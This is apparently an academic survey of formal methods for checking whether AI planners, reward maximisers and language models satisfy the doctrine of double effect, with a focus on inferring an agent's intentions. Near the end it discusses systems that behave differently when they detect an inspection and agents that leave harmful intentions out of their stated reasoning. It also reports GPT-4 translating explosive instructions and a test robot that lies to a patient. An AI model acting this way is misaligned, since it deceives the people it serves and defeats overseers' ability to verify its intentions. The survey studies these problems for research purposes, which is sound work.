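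Other researchers have designed similar layers. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes an autonomous system that passes its options to an "ethical arbiter". Separate modules turn the information about each option into logic or equations, and the arbiter reasons over the result and reports back. An arbiter that only compares casualties needs just the options and their likely results, but a double-effect layer also needs the system's goals.

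### The grey-box requirement

A black-box system, at one extreme, takes in sensor data and produces actions but reveals nothing else. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider such a system impossible to verify for double effect. An inspector could ask it for its intentions but would have to trust the answer. A white-box system, at the other extreme, lets the inspector read its beliefs and intentions at any time. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the example of belief-desire-intention agents, which derive their decisions explicitly from those three components. Agents trained by machine learning plan only implicitly.

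The grey-box requirement is a minimum for systems between these extremes. For a system a at any time t, the inspector must be able to assert the following, whenever they are true:

1. The system intends φ, or does not intend φ: (¬)I(a, t, φ).
2. The system is under no prohibition on φ in situation σ: ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬φ).

The bracketed negation in the first item is useful because a system that could also expose what it does *not* intend would support the stricter version of F3b.

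The two items cover F1 and F3, but F2 and F4 also need utilities and a description of what the act causes. That description must come from the system or from someone who models its surroundings, and a neural network may not contain one in a form a theorem prover can use.

### Two cars and a dog

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars to show that an inspector needs to know a system's intentions as well as its utilities. The cars, d₁ and d₂, have the same utility function and available actions, but d₂ has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Each car must hit either a human or a dog, and each hits the dog. The first car complies with double effect, but the second fails F3b.

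The cars can have the same utilities, even though only one of them likes killing dogs, if "utility" means μ, the moral value that the inspector assigns to each outcome. The example then shows that moral values don't determine what a car intends. But the cars' own preferences differ, so those preferences may still determine what each car intends.

The example also shows that the layer's verdict on d₂, though a good reason to keep it off the road, is a poor guide to what it should do while driving. Hitting the human fails F2, so d₂ has no compliant option. If the layer vetoed hitting the dog and the car hit the human instead, the check would have made things worse.

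Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's second argument is that an agent's intentions cannot be computed from its own preferences alone. Winning a million dollars has high utility, but most rational agents do not intend to win it because they know it is out of reach. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that intention depends at least on utility and the perceived probability of success, and leave open how the two combine.

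This refutes the simplest derivation, on which agents intend whatever they value highly. But someone can intend an unlikely outcome. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) cites the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, on which a person intends an outcome if they want it, believe that their act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. Someone who buys a lottery ticket in order to win meets all three conditions, even though they are unlikely to win.

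An agent can value an outcome and expect it to happen without acting for the sake of it. A self-driving car might assign positive utility to a clean windscreen and predict that rain will wash it on the way, but make the journey for another reason. Adding probabilities to the utilities still leaves out the agent's reason for acting.

### Finding means in a plan

The first of the paper's two sketches applies the conditions to a planner in the style of STRIPS, a classic planning system. A state is a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can use it, and lists of the facts it adds and deletes. The planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal.

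The goal makes this an easy case, because the inspector can treat it as the system's intention. If the designer also ranks the actions as forbidden, neutral or obligatory, the planner satisfies the grey-box requirement. F4 still needs a definition of means, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest one that uses the plan instead of deleting people from a theory. An effect e₁ is a means to e₂ if the plan contains actions a₁ and a₂ such that:

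```
e₁ ∈ pre(a₁),   e₂ ∈ additions(a₂),   and a₁ comes before a₂
```

In words, an earlier action requires e₁ and a later action adds e₂. The simplest plan for the footbridge case has one step:

```
push    requires: on_bridge(P3)    adds: dead_on_track(P3), safe(P1)
```

A one-step plan has no earlier action, so nothing in it can count as a means and the push satisfies F4. Splitting the plan in two does not help:

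```
push    requires: on_bridge(P3)        adds: dead_on_track(P3)
halt    requires: dead_on_track(P3)    adds: safe(P1)
```

The action that requires the death is now the same one that makes P1 safe, so it does not come *before* that action. The definition first detects the harm when the modeller adds a third step:

```
push    requires: on_bridge(P3)        adds: dead_on_track(P3)
halt    requires: dead_on_track(P3)    adds: stopped(trolley)
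leave   requires: stopped(trolley)     adds: safe(P1)
```

Changing "before" to "no later than" would catch the two-step plan as well, but not the one-step plan, where no action requires the death.

The definition also makes the opposite error. Suppose a household robot knocks over a vase while fetching a patient's medicine:

```
fetch   requires: in_cupboard(medicine)    adds: has(medicine), broken(vase)
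sweep   requires: broken(vase)             adds: clear(floor)
give    requires: has(medicine)            adds: treated(patient)
```

Sweeping contributes nothing to the treatment, but it requires a broken vase and comes before *give*, so the breakage counts as a means to treating the patient. If the robot sweeps after *give* instead, the breakage counts as a side effect, even though the two actions are independent.

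F4 can forbid an action even when the agent did not cause the harm. Suppose a surgical plan has an action *anaesthetise* that requires injured(patient), followed by *operate*, which adds recovered(patient). The injury then counts as a means to the recovery. F4 would forbid the operation because it covers any bad fluent that holds after the agent starts to act.

Treating the goal as the whole intention raises a further difficulty, because on Foot's definition people also intend the means they choose. A planner that works backwards from safe(P1) in the two-step plan adopts dead_on_track(P3) as a subgoal. If the inspector counted subgoals as intentions, the push would fail F3b. But a planner that searches forwards could find the same plan without that subgoal, so the verdict would depend on the search method.

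### Deleting an effect and replaying the plan

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, criticised the STRIPS sketch because it does not allow for different actions serving different parts of a goal, or for combinations of actions acting as a cause. Their own definition deletes the harmful effect, replays the plan while skipping any action whose preconditions no longer hold, and checks whether the plan still reaches the goal. The original means operator instead deletes every formula that mentions the victim.

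Their planning language also includes *exogenous actions*, which are events that happen at fixed times without any action by the agent. In their footbridge model, pushing changes the man's state from `onBridge` to `deadOnTrack`. The trolley advances at time 1 and kills the five if he is still on the bridge. If `deadOnTrack` is deleted from the effects of the push, he stays on the bridge and the five die, so his death counts as a means to saving them.

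The table compares the two definitions on the plans above.

| Plan | 2017 sketch | 2019 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Push, with death and safety listed as two effects of one action | Side effect | Side effect |
| Push, with the trolley as a separate event | No such events | Means |
| Push in two steps | Side effect | Means |
| Push in three steps | Means | Means |
| Sweeping before giving the medicine | Means | Side effect |
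| Sweeping after giving the medicine | Side effect | Side effect |
| Operating on an injured patient | Means | Side effect |

The first row is a reminder that neither definition can find a dependence that the modeller left out.

The definition allows the inspector to delete the effect from any selection of the plan's actions. Lindner and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a plan that makes an object visible by both switching on a lamp and lighting a candle. The object stays visible if the inspector deletes the light from only one action, so the inspector must also try deleting it from both. In another plan, the agent presses a lamp's toggle switch twice, and the lamp's final state changes if the inspector deletes the effect of one press but not if the inspector deletes the effects of both.

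They then define double effect for a whole plan. The plan is permissible if it meets five conditions:

1. No action in the plan has negative utility in itself.
2. At least one goal fact has positive utility.
3. No goal fact has negative utility.
4. No harmful fact in the final state is a means to a goal fact.
5. The final state has positive total utility.

In the paper's version of the switch case, the five survivors count +5 and the dead man −1, so the total is 4 and the plan passes. The push also totals 4, but it fails condition 4. It fails condition 1 too, because the model assigns pushing a utility of −1.

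Whether the man's death counts as a means depends on the single value `deadOnTrack`, which combines his death with his position. If a modeller instead uses separate variables for his position and for whether he is alive, deleting only the death leaves his body on the track and the five safe. The death then counts as a side effect, which is the problem of closeness again. If the modeller also gives pushing a utility of zero, the plan meets all five conditions.

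Condition 4 also misses harms caused by exogenous events, because the definition deletes only the effects of the agent's own actions. In a loop case modelled this way, the agent throws a switch and the trolley kills the man, so his death is not among the effects deleted.

Condition 4 also covers only harms that remain in the final state. A cleaning robot could lock a resident in her room to keep her out of the way, then release her when it finished. Lindner and colleagues suggest recording temporary harms with a permanent fact such as `was_locked_in`. This works for their separate rule against causing harm, which is tested by skipping whole actions. It doesn't work for condition 4, because deleting only the record leaves the door locked, so the robot can still clean. Condition 4 would also have to cover intermediate states.

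Condition 5 has a different fault. It rates the final state instead of the change the plan makes. If the switch model also included an unrelated, unpreventable flood worth −10, the total after throwing the switch would be −6 and the rescue would be impermissible. Subtracting the utility of what would happen without the plan would remove the flood from the calculation.

### How hard is the check?

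Lindner and colleagues proved that checking a plan for double effect is co-NP-complete. An inspector can show that a plan fails condition 4 by naming a harm and the actions from which to delete it, and anyone can check this quickly by replaying the plan. To show that a plan passes, the inspector may have to rule out every selection of actions. If only one action produces the harm, a single replay is enough, but if 20 actions produce it, there are more than a million selections. No known method avoids this kind of growth in every case.

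The check always ends, however, unlike a search for a proof in DCEC. It is also probably easier than checking whether a plan is best on utilitarian grounds, which is PSPACE-complete, because the utilitarian check has to cover every state that another plan could reach. The double-effect check covers only the proposed plan, so it cannot rule out that plan on the grounds that another would do less harm.

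A failed check can also provide an explanation. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) extracts the facts responsible for a verdict. In one example, the badness of lying is a necessary and sufficient reason a plan is impermissible.

### HERA and its hand-written intentions

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel had already built a related system for single actions, described in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (2017). HERA is a software library that checks an action against several ethical principles, including double effect, and the researchers used it in a robot called IMMANUEL. HERA represents a situation with true-or-false equations that link actions to consequences. The modeller also lists what the agent intends by each action. The action must causally influence everything listed, so the modeller cannot list winning a million dollars as the intention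 behind an action that has no effect on whether the agent wins.

One of the test cases concerns an elderly-care robot that wants Mr Smith to exercise. It tells him, falsely, that its owners will send it to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. The causal chain is:

```
lie → false belief → motivation → exercise → health
```

The false belief has a utility of −1 and health has a utility of +5. The robot's listed intention is health, so its act passes the conditions on intention, as both acts did in the 2017 trolley tests. The act fails the condition on means because Mr Smith would not exercise without the false belief.

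HERA's verdicts also depend on how the modeller writes the equations. Lindner and colleagues model the switch case with two equations: the man dies if the agent acts, and the five die if the agent does not. Both are also true of pushing a man off a footbridge. For HERA to forbid the push, the modeller must replace the second equation with "the five die unless the man does".

HERA and the 2019 definition for plans can also disagree about a boat so overloaded that it will sink unless the crew throw the biggest person overboard. He will drown either way, so throwing him overboard does not count as a cause of his death, and HERA permits it. The 2019 definition can forbid it. If the act's only effect is `drowned_overboard`, deleting that effect leaves him in the boat, which sinks with everyone aboard. His death then counts as a means to saving the others, even though it was unavoidable.

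Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that people have to build HERA's models by hand. They extended the system to handle uncertainty about which outcomes are good, but left uncertainty about causes and intentions to future work.

### Adding goals to a reward maximiser

The paper's second sketch concerns systems that, unlike planners, have no stated goal and only maximise a reward. In a Markov decision process, each action moves the system from one state to another with some probability, and the system receives rewards as it goes. In the partially observable version (POMDP), the system does not directly see which state it is in, as *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains. One example is a self-driving car that cannot see round a corner.

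These models normally treat a state as a single unit. A reward of 9 for a state doesn't indicate which effects were good and which were bad. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore propose splitting each state into variables and giving a utility to each value:

```
reward(s)  =  Σ μ(variable = value)
```

Suppose arriving is worth 10, hitting a dog −1 and hitting a person −100. A state in which the car has arrived and hit a dog has a reward of 10 − 1 = 9, and the inspector can now see both parts of that sum. The designer supplies the intention by adding one or more goal states, which the system tries to reach while maximising its reward on the way.

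The sketch uses one function, μ, both as the system's reward and as the measure of how morally good or bad an effect is. This defeats the purpose of the two-cars example. If d₂ gets a positive reward for killing a dog, perhaps +5, the 2017 definitions count the dog's death as a good effect. F3b then does not forbid the car to intend the death, and intending it even helps the car satisfy F3a. An inspector needs two functions, one for the system's reward and one for moral value.

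The goal also has to be a partial description of a state. In the switch case, P3 is dead in every reachable state where P1 and P2 survive. If the goal is a complete state, the agent therefore intends P3's death as part of it, and throwing the switch fails F3b. The designer should specify only that P1 and P2 are alive.

The logic of intention must then exclude the side effect from what the agent intends. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) discusses agents who intend φ and know that φ is equivalent to ψ, but do not intend ψ. The bystander at the switch is such an agent, since he knows that P1 and P2 will live if and only if P3 dies. If the logic extended an agent's intentions to everything he knows to be equivalent, it would imply that the bystander intends P3's death.

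### Does the added goal report an intention?

The answer depends partly on how the designer adds the goal. If the goal is only a label on a finished system, it doesn't affect what the system does, and the designer has merely stipulated an intention. But a system that rejects any course of action that misses the goal is actually pursuing it. F3a requires only one good intention, so a goal of this second kind could satisfy it.

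F3b needs to know about *every* harmful intention, and even a goal that guides the system cannot show that it has no others. Suppose both cars have the goal of arriving and lose one point of reward per minute. The direct road takes 10 minutes. A longer road takes 12 minutes and passes a park, where the car will hit a dog. The first car loses another point for hitting the dog, while the second gains 5:

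| Car | Direct road | Road past the park | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | −10 | −12 − 1 = −13 | Direct road |
| d₂ | −10 | −12 + 5 = −7 | Road past the park |

(The table leaves out the reward for arriving, which is the same on both roads.)

The second car goes out of its way to kill a dog, but its declared intention is only to arrive. It passes F3b because the record contains no intention to harm. The dog's death does not help the car to arrive, so the car would also pass a sound test for F4. If the moral value of arriving is 10 and that of the dog's death is −1, the detour can also satisfy F2. If no rule prohibits the road past the park, the car then satisfies every formal condition.

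An inspector could respond by treating everything with a positive reward as intended. This would catch d₂, but it would also count a clean windscreen as the purpose of a journey. Rewards don't reliably separate means from ends either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies agents that conflate a human's instrumental goals, which serve other goals, with terminal goals, which the human wants for their own sake. Designers might reward a car for having a charged battery because they want it to complete journeys, but an inspector couldn't tell this from the reward alone.

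The sketch does not define what counts as a means in a decision process. One could adapt the 2019 test by blocking the harmful change to a variable and recalculating the chance of reaching the goal. But the chance might fall from 90% to 60% instead of to zero, so the inspector would need a rule for harms that make success more likely without being necessary for it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their formalisation cannot handle uncertainty, and they planned to extend it with probabilities.

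*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) treats side effects in almost the opposite way to double effect. It penalises a reward-maximising agent for its impact on its surroundings, which discourages unnecessary side effects but lets the agent do whatever its task requires. The agent should walk round a vase in its path but still break eggs to make an omelette. On a footbridge, where only a man's body can stop the trolley, such an agent might push him if the rescue was worth more than the penalty. Double effect forbids this because his death is necessary to the plan. The penalty could still help with the case that double effect handles badly, in which the agent could reach the same goal with less harm.

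### Related work from 2025 and 2026

Recent projects have used parts of this approach without checking plans for double effect. Principles2Plan, a prototype by Zhong and colleagues, works with a classical planner, the kind of system covered by the STRIPS sketch. Zhong and colleagues doubt that ethical planning can be fully automatic, because the meaning of a principle such as beneficence depends heavily on context. Anyone assigning utilities or prohibitions to a planner's actions would face the same difficulty.

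*MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make sequences of decisions, ranks moral rules by priority. One of its rankings puts avoiding personal harm to humans above minimising the number of humans harmed. If only the push counts as personal harm, this ranking would forbid pushing a man off a footbridge and permit throwing the switch. It can be applied without information about intentions, but it would treat d₁ and d₂ alike when each hits a dog to spare a human. If distance made the harm impersonal, it could also permit dropping a man in front of a trolley by remote control, which double effect forbids.

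*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a "deontological agent", and one of its articles is the doctrine of double effect. A model that follows this article has to classify its own intentions. An inspector who sees only the model's answers has to trust its report of those intentions, which is the problem Govindarajulu and Bringsjord identified in black-box systems.

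## Inferring intentions that a system does not state

F3a and F3b concern what an agent intends, and many systems keep no record of that. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concluded that nobody can verify a black-box system for double effect, because an inspector who asks for its intentions has to trust the answer. Yet people often work out one another's intentions without asking. In Foot's tram example, the driver leaves the one man on the track alone if he reaches safety against the tunnel wall, which shows that the driver did not want him dead. Several researchers have used this kind of reasoning to define an agent's intentions in terms of its preferences or behaviour.

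### Intention as a reason for acting

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from a test of whether an agent intended an outcome of its act. The agent intended the outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other act would make the other act just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

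The formal definition builds on one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They describe a situation by a causal model, which consists of variables and of equations that calculate each variable from its causes. The agent also has a utility function U. Leaving out probabilities, the definition is:

```
An agent that does α intends to affect the variables O  iff  there are
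a set O′ that contains O and an alternative act β such that
   1.  U(α)  ≤  U(β, with O′ held at the values that α would give it)
   2.  no smaller part of O′ satisfies line 1
```

The definition uses sets because an agent can have several reasons. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. If he wants both dead, either death alone would be reason enough to plant it, so only fixing both deaths removes his reason, and he intends both. If he wants only Rufus dead, fixing Rufus's death is enough, and the second line of the definition excludes Sibella's death, which is a side effect.

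In the trolley cases, it is enough to test one outcome at a time. Suppose each death lowers the agent's score by 1. Throwing the switch, pushing P3 and diverting the trolley in the loop case each score −1, because P3 dies, while doing nothing scores −2. The table shows what doing nothing would score if one outcome of the act happened anyway. The agent intends the outcome if that score is −1 or higher.

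| Outcome held fixed | Switch | Footbridge | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 and P2 survive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The trolley hits P3 | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| P3 is dead | −3 | −3 | −3 |

In the switch case, the agent intends only the rescue. In the footbridge and loop cases, the agent also intends the trolley to hit P3, but not P3's death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner obtain this result for the loop themselves. They add that the agent intends the death if the model uses a single variable for the collision and the death, and they think such a model suits a person who cannot imagine one without the other. The problem of closeness therefore remains, because the push fails F3b only if the modeller merges the two variables or counts the collision itself as a harm.

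Even so, the definition derives an intended means from an intended end, which DCEC does not. Also unlike DCEC, it can show that an agent does not intend an outcome, as in the table, where the bystander at the switch does *not* intend P3's death. The stricter version of F3b needs negative results of this kind.

The definition can also help with F4. If an agent intends a harm that it dislikes in itself, it must want the harm for its effects, so the harm is a means. But F4 covers every good effect of an act, including benefits that the agent does not care about, and the definition does not help with those.

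### Kamm's party and the loop

Under the causal definition, as in Kamm's account, the host of the party does not intend the guests to feel indebted. Suppose the fun is worth 5 and having to clean up alone would subtract 7, so a party with helpful guests scores 5. If the friends felt indebted without a party, staying at home would still score 0. The host therefore has a reason to give the party that does not depend on their indebtedness.

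For the loop, however, the table supports Kamm's critics, because the bystander intends the trolley to hit P3. This result depends on the test's odd requirement that the modeller suppose the trolley hits P3 although nobody diverted it. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's model, a trolley that hits P3 always stops before it reaches the others, so doing nothing scores −1 under that supposition.

Like Kamm, a modeller could instead treat the threat from the front and the threat from behind as separate threats. Under the equations, an undiverted trolley would then kill P1 and P2 from the front, whatever happens to P3. Doing nothing would score −3, so the bystander would not intend the collision. On the footbridge, the collision removes the threat from the front, so the pusher would still intend it.

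These are Kamm's verdicts on both cases. The earlier attempt to obtain them used separate fluents for the two threats, and it required the bystander to care only about frontal collisions. Here it is enough that the bystander wants P1 and P2 to live. But no observation could show which equations are right, because a trolley cannot hit a man on a track it has not entered.

### The agent's preferences, options and beliefs

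To apply the definition, an inspector needs the agent's own utilities, which may differ from the moral values in μ. For example, the two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid a human might both lose 100 for hitting the human, while d₁ loses 1 for hitting the dog and d₂ gains 5. If the human were certain to survive, d₁ would no longer prefer to hit the dog, so it intends only to spare the human. d₂ would still prefer to hit the dog, so it intends the dog's death as well. In this case, the cars' preferences and a causal model are enough to determine what each car intends.

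The definition also distinguishes valuing an outcome from intending it. For example, most people value winning a million dollars but do not intend to win it. Ward and colleagues prove that, under their version, an agent intends only outcomes that its decisions cause in the agent's own model of the world. Someone who doesn't buy a lottery ticket therefore cannot intend to win the lottery.

Welcome side effects are harder to handle. Suppose a car assigns a value of 1 to a clean windscreen and expects rain to wash it on the way to its destination. If the drive has a disutility of 2, the car would stay at home if its goal of arriving were guaranteed without the drive, so it intends only to arrive. If the disutility is 0.5, the wash alone would justify the trip, and the car counts as intending that too. This may be a mistake, since an agent can have a sufficient reason for an act without acting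 for that reason.

The result also depends on which alternatives the inspector considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave this choice open, but suggest including the default act and sometimes what society regards as the moral act. Suppose a bystander who hates P3 sends the trolley towards him even though there is an empty third track. If the inspector compares this with doing nothing, the bystander intends both to save P1 and P2 and to kill P3. If the inspector compares it with using the empty track, the bystander intends only to kill P3, because the empty track would also have saved P1 and P2. He fails F3b under both comparisons, but passes F3a only under the first.

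Finally, the causal model has to represent the agent's beliefs. Ward and colleagues discuss a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him who loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In the man's model, the uncle and the pedestrian are separate variables, so he does not intend to kill the pedestrian. The same reasoning can apply to the bystander who mistakes P3 for a dark shape. A causal model can therefore avoid the faulty substitution that led Govindarajulu and Bringsjord to modal logic, provided the inspector knows how the agent sees the situation.

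Ward and colleagues offer a shortcut that needs no numbers. An agent can intend an outcome only if the causal diagram contains a path from the agent's decision, through that outcome, to the agent's utility. In the switch case, an inspector can use this test to rule out that the bystander intends P3's death only if the bystander is indifferent to it. If the bystander cares about P3, the path exists, because the death lowers the bystander's utility.

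### Inferring preferences from one act

An inspector who doesn't know an agent's utilities can try to infer them from what it does. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) modelled how people might do this. Under its definition, an agent intends the smallest set of outcomes whose removal from the causal diagram would change its best plan. This definition resembles the later one and gives the same results for the switch and the loop.

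An observer in their model begins with probabilities for what the agent might want. After seeing the act, the observer updates them by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of any motive that made the act more likely. The researchers asked 100 people about 11 versions of the switch case, varying the number of people on each track and sometimes putting the agent's brother on one of them. The model's predictions correlated with the answers at 0.97 using five adjustable parameters, and at 0.95 in a version with three.

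The published parameters show how much a single act can reveal. They imply a starting probability of 14.5% that the agent wants the people on the side track dead. If the agent then kills one stranger to save five, the probability falls to about 8%. If the agent kills five to save one, it rises to about 49%. (These figures assume that the model's random noise has the same distribution on both tracks, and ignore the small cost of throwing a switch.)

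So even a terrible exchange leaves the observer unsure, and an ordinary rescue mostly confirms the observer's initial charitable assumption. That assumption is reasonable for human beings, who seldom want strangers dead. A machine may have quite different aims, so its inspector would have to justify the starting probability. The method can supply only probabilistic evidence for F3a and F3b, and any error in the starting assumption would affect F3b in particular.

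A single act can also mislead an observer when it is part of a longer plan. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues imagine a bystander who diverts a trolley from one person towards five, then throws a second switch that sends it down an empty track, so nobody dies. An observer who saw only the first switch could easily conclude that the bystander wanted to kill the five.

### Changing the situation

Ward and colleagues also give a purely behavioural definition of intention that requires no access to an agent's utilities. The inspector guarantees an outcome whatever the agent does and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. If it does, the agent intended that outcome. When several outcomes matter together, the inspector has to find the smallest set that changes the agent's behaviour when guaranteed. The researchers concede that checking every set is infeasible in practice.

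They apply this definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the right-hand end of each level. An agent trained only on such levels ignored a coin placed in front of it and kept running to the end. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was right in front of it. By the behavioural definition, only the second agent intended to get the coin. On the normal levels, an inspector could not have distinguished the aim of getting the coin from the aim of reaching the end, because both are in the same place.

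The same method would separate two bystanders at the switch:

| Change to the case | Bystander who wants to save P1 and P2 | Bystander who wants P3 dead |
|---|---|---|
| P1 and P2 have already escaped | Leaves the switch alone | Throws the switch |
| P3 has already left the side track | Throws the switch | Leaves the switch alone |
| There is an empty third track | Uses the empty track | Sends the trolley towards P3 |

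A bystander who wants both outcomes would behave like the rescuer in the second row and like the killer in the other two, so the inspector needs to test more than one change. The results could support F3a and the stricter version of F3b without any statement from the system.

It is harder to find out whether an agent uses a harm as a means. Somebody who pushes P3 off the footbridge to save P1 and P2 would also do nothing if P1 and P2 had already escaped, and would push a rock instead if there were one. In both respects he resembles the well-meaning bystander at the switch. The inspector could look for a difference by removing P3 from the scenario. Without P3, the bystander would still throw the switch in the ordinary case but would not divert the trolley in the loop case. Kamm would reject this difference as evidence of intention, but it bears directly on F4.

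Behaviour can also fail to show whether an agent wants something for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may believe vegetables are healthier. The difference matters for predicting what Alice will do next, but not for applying F3b, which forbids an agent to intend a harm either as an end or as a means.

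Some learning systems cannot predict the effects of their acts but have a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. For these, *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* suggests using disappointment to test for aims. Suppose d₁ and d₂ are both on the road past the park when the dog runs away. Then d₂'s total reward falls from −7 to −12, while d₁'s rises from −13 to −12. An inspector who could read the value functions would see that the dog's escape had set back only d₂'s aims.

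The test produces both false positives and false negatives. A car's expected reward also falls when the rain fails to wash its windscreen, even if it was not driving to get clean. The man who pushes P3 would not be disappointed if P3 stopped the trolley and survived, so the test would not detect an intention to kill.

### A numerical measure of intention

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a measure for systems that act in a Markov decision process. For a given event, such as a collision, they calculate its probability under the agent's policy and under the policies that make it most and least likely:

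```
                        P(event, agent)  −  P(event, lowest)
intention-quotient  =  ───────────────────────────────────────
                        P(event, highest)  −  P(event, lowest)
```

The denominator, which they call the *scope of agency*, measures how much any driver could have affected the outcome. If it is small, they draw no conclusion. In their experiments, they treated an average quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, provided the average scope of agency was at least 0.5.

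In one simulation, a car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18 because braking could do little by then, so the method generated variations of the scene by changing the road surface, the pedestrian's caution and the visibility. With 21 scenes in all, the quotient for this car was 0.86 and the scope of agency 0.52, which counts as evidence that the car meant to hit the pedestrian. A second car had a quotient of 0.14. A third car's quotient was still near 0.53 after 100 scenes, so the method reached no verdict on it.

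The measure gives the wrong result in the standard switch case. P3 certainly dies if the bystander throws the switch and certainly survives otherwise, so the quotient and the scope of agency are both 1. Under this method, that would count as evidence that the bystander intended P3's death. An unavoidable side effect can score as high as a goal because the method measures only how strongly a policy favours an event.

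A low quotient is more useful because it suggests that the agent was not trying to cause the harm, so it could support the stricter F3b. The method would also detect d₂'s detour past the park, and an inspector could add similar choices, such as an empty third track, to the set of scenes. None of this tests F4, because the quotient does not indicate what purpose the event served.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues describe their results as incomplete evidence of intention, partly because one cannot tell from a policy what the agent believes. Their method also needs an accurate model of the agent's surroundings and a policy in a form their software can analyse, and a neural network is not automatically in that form.

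### How far behaviour can settle the question

Ward and colleagues' two definitions are equivalent only for an agent that chooses the best policy for its utilities under every change to the situation, and that changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. A rescuer who throws the switch out of habit, even after P1 and P2 have escaped, would appear to intend to kill.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) sets out similar conditions for identifying a goal from behaviour. The observer must see everything relevant and be able to design new environments, and the agent must maximise its utility and generalise perfectly. These conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on what an agent's past behaviour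 can reveal about it in a new setting, even assuming that a model of the world guides the agent.

A system that can recognise a test poses a further difficulty. If it wanted P3 dead, it could use the empty track whenever it detected an inspection. The inspector would not have to trust the system's answers, but would still have to trust it to behave the same way whether or not it was being tested.

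The claim that black boxes are impossible to verify is therefore correct if "verify" means "prove", but it is too strong as a claim about evidence. An inspector who can change the situation may learn a good deal without reading the system's internal states or asking it anything.

### Testing language models by editing the prompt

An inspector can change a language model's situation by editing the text it is given. Ward and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help. When the researchers added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin instead. They took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek medical attention.

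In another test, the model was instructed to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped once the user mentioned a banana. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting at bananas, which shows that it was not just responding to any new word in the prompt.

The last example produced a dubious result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Because the model's behaviour changed when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, the definition implies that it had intended the user to learn how to make C-4.

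Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it did not intend to teach anyone to make it. Or it may have recognised their purpose from the start, and the new wording made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In that case, it may originally have intended to teach the user to make the explosive.

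The edit was supposed to change only one fact, but it also revealed what the text was about. Similarly, in a test for double effect, telling a model that P3 will die anyway might change how it interprets the whole situation, or lead it to identify the scenario as a trolley problem. The test could then detect a harmful intention where there was none, or miss a real one, and either error would affect F3b.

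*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why these cases are hard to resolve. We can usually interpret an animal's behaviour because we have a good idea of what it wants, such as food or a mate. With a language model, we may know neither its goals nor its beliefs, and many combinations of the two would explain the same answer. In ordinary conversation, a model also does little besides talk, so if it makes two contradictory statements, no separate action shows which one it believes. The paper suggests that models that act, such as coding agents, might provide better evidence because their actions can contradict their words.

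A model's opinions about moral dilemmas are a different kind of evidence. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) presents models with dilemmas in which different acts produce the same outcome, such as redirecting a threat or using an innocent person as a means. It does not score the answers against a single correct verdict, and it warns that sophisticated moral arguments may reflect skill with the language of rights and principles. A model that can explain why the push uses P3 as a means might help an inspector draft the facts for F4, but its explanation would not show what the model intends when it acts.

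### Stated reasoning and internal probes

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which may reveal aims that the answer leaves out. Ward and colleagues tested this in a variant of the banana game. They told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and instructed it to write down its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it first needed the user to say "monkey", and its behaviour matched this stated means, since it moved on to "banana" once the user had said "monkey".

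If an agent in a trolley case wrote "the trolley has to hit P3 for this to work", that would be strong evidence that it intended the collision. If the agent was right about the causes, the remark could also help show that F4 fails. The absence of such a remark is much weaker evidence that the agent did not intend the collision, because an agent can leave harmful intentions out of its written reasoning. An inspector who copied intentions into Γ from that reasoning would then pass the agent on F3b.

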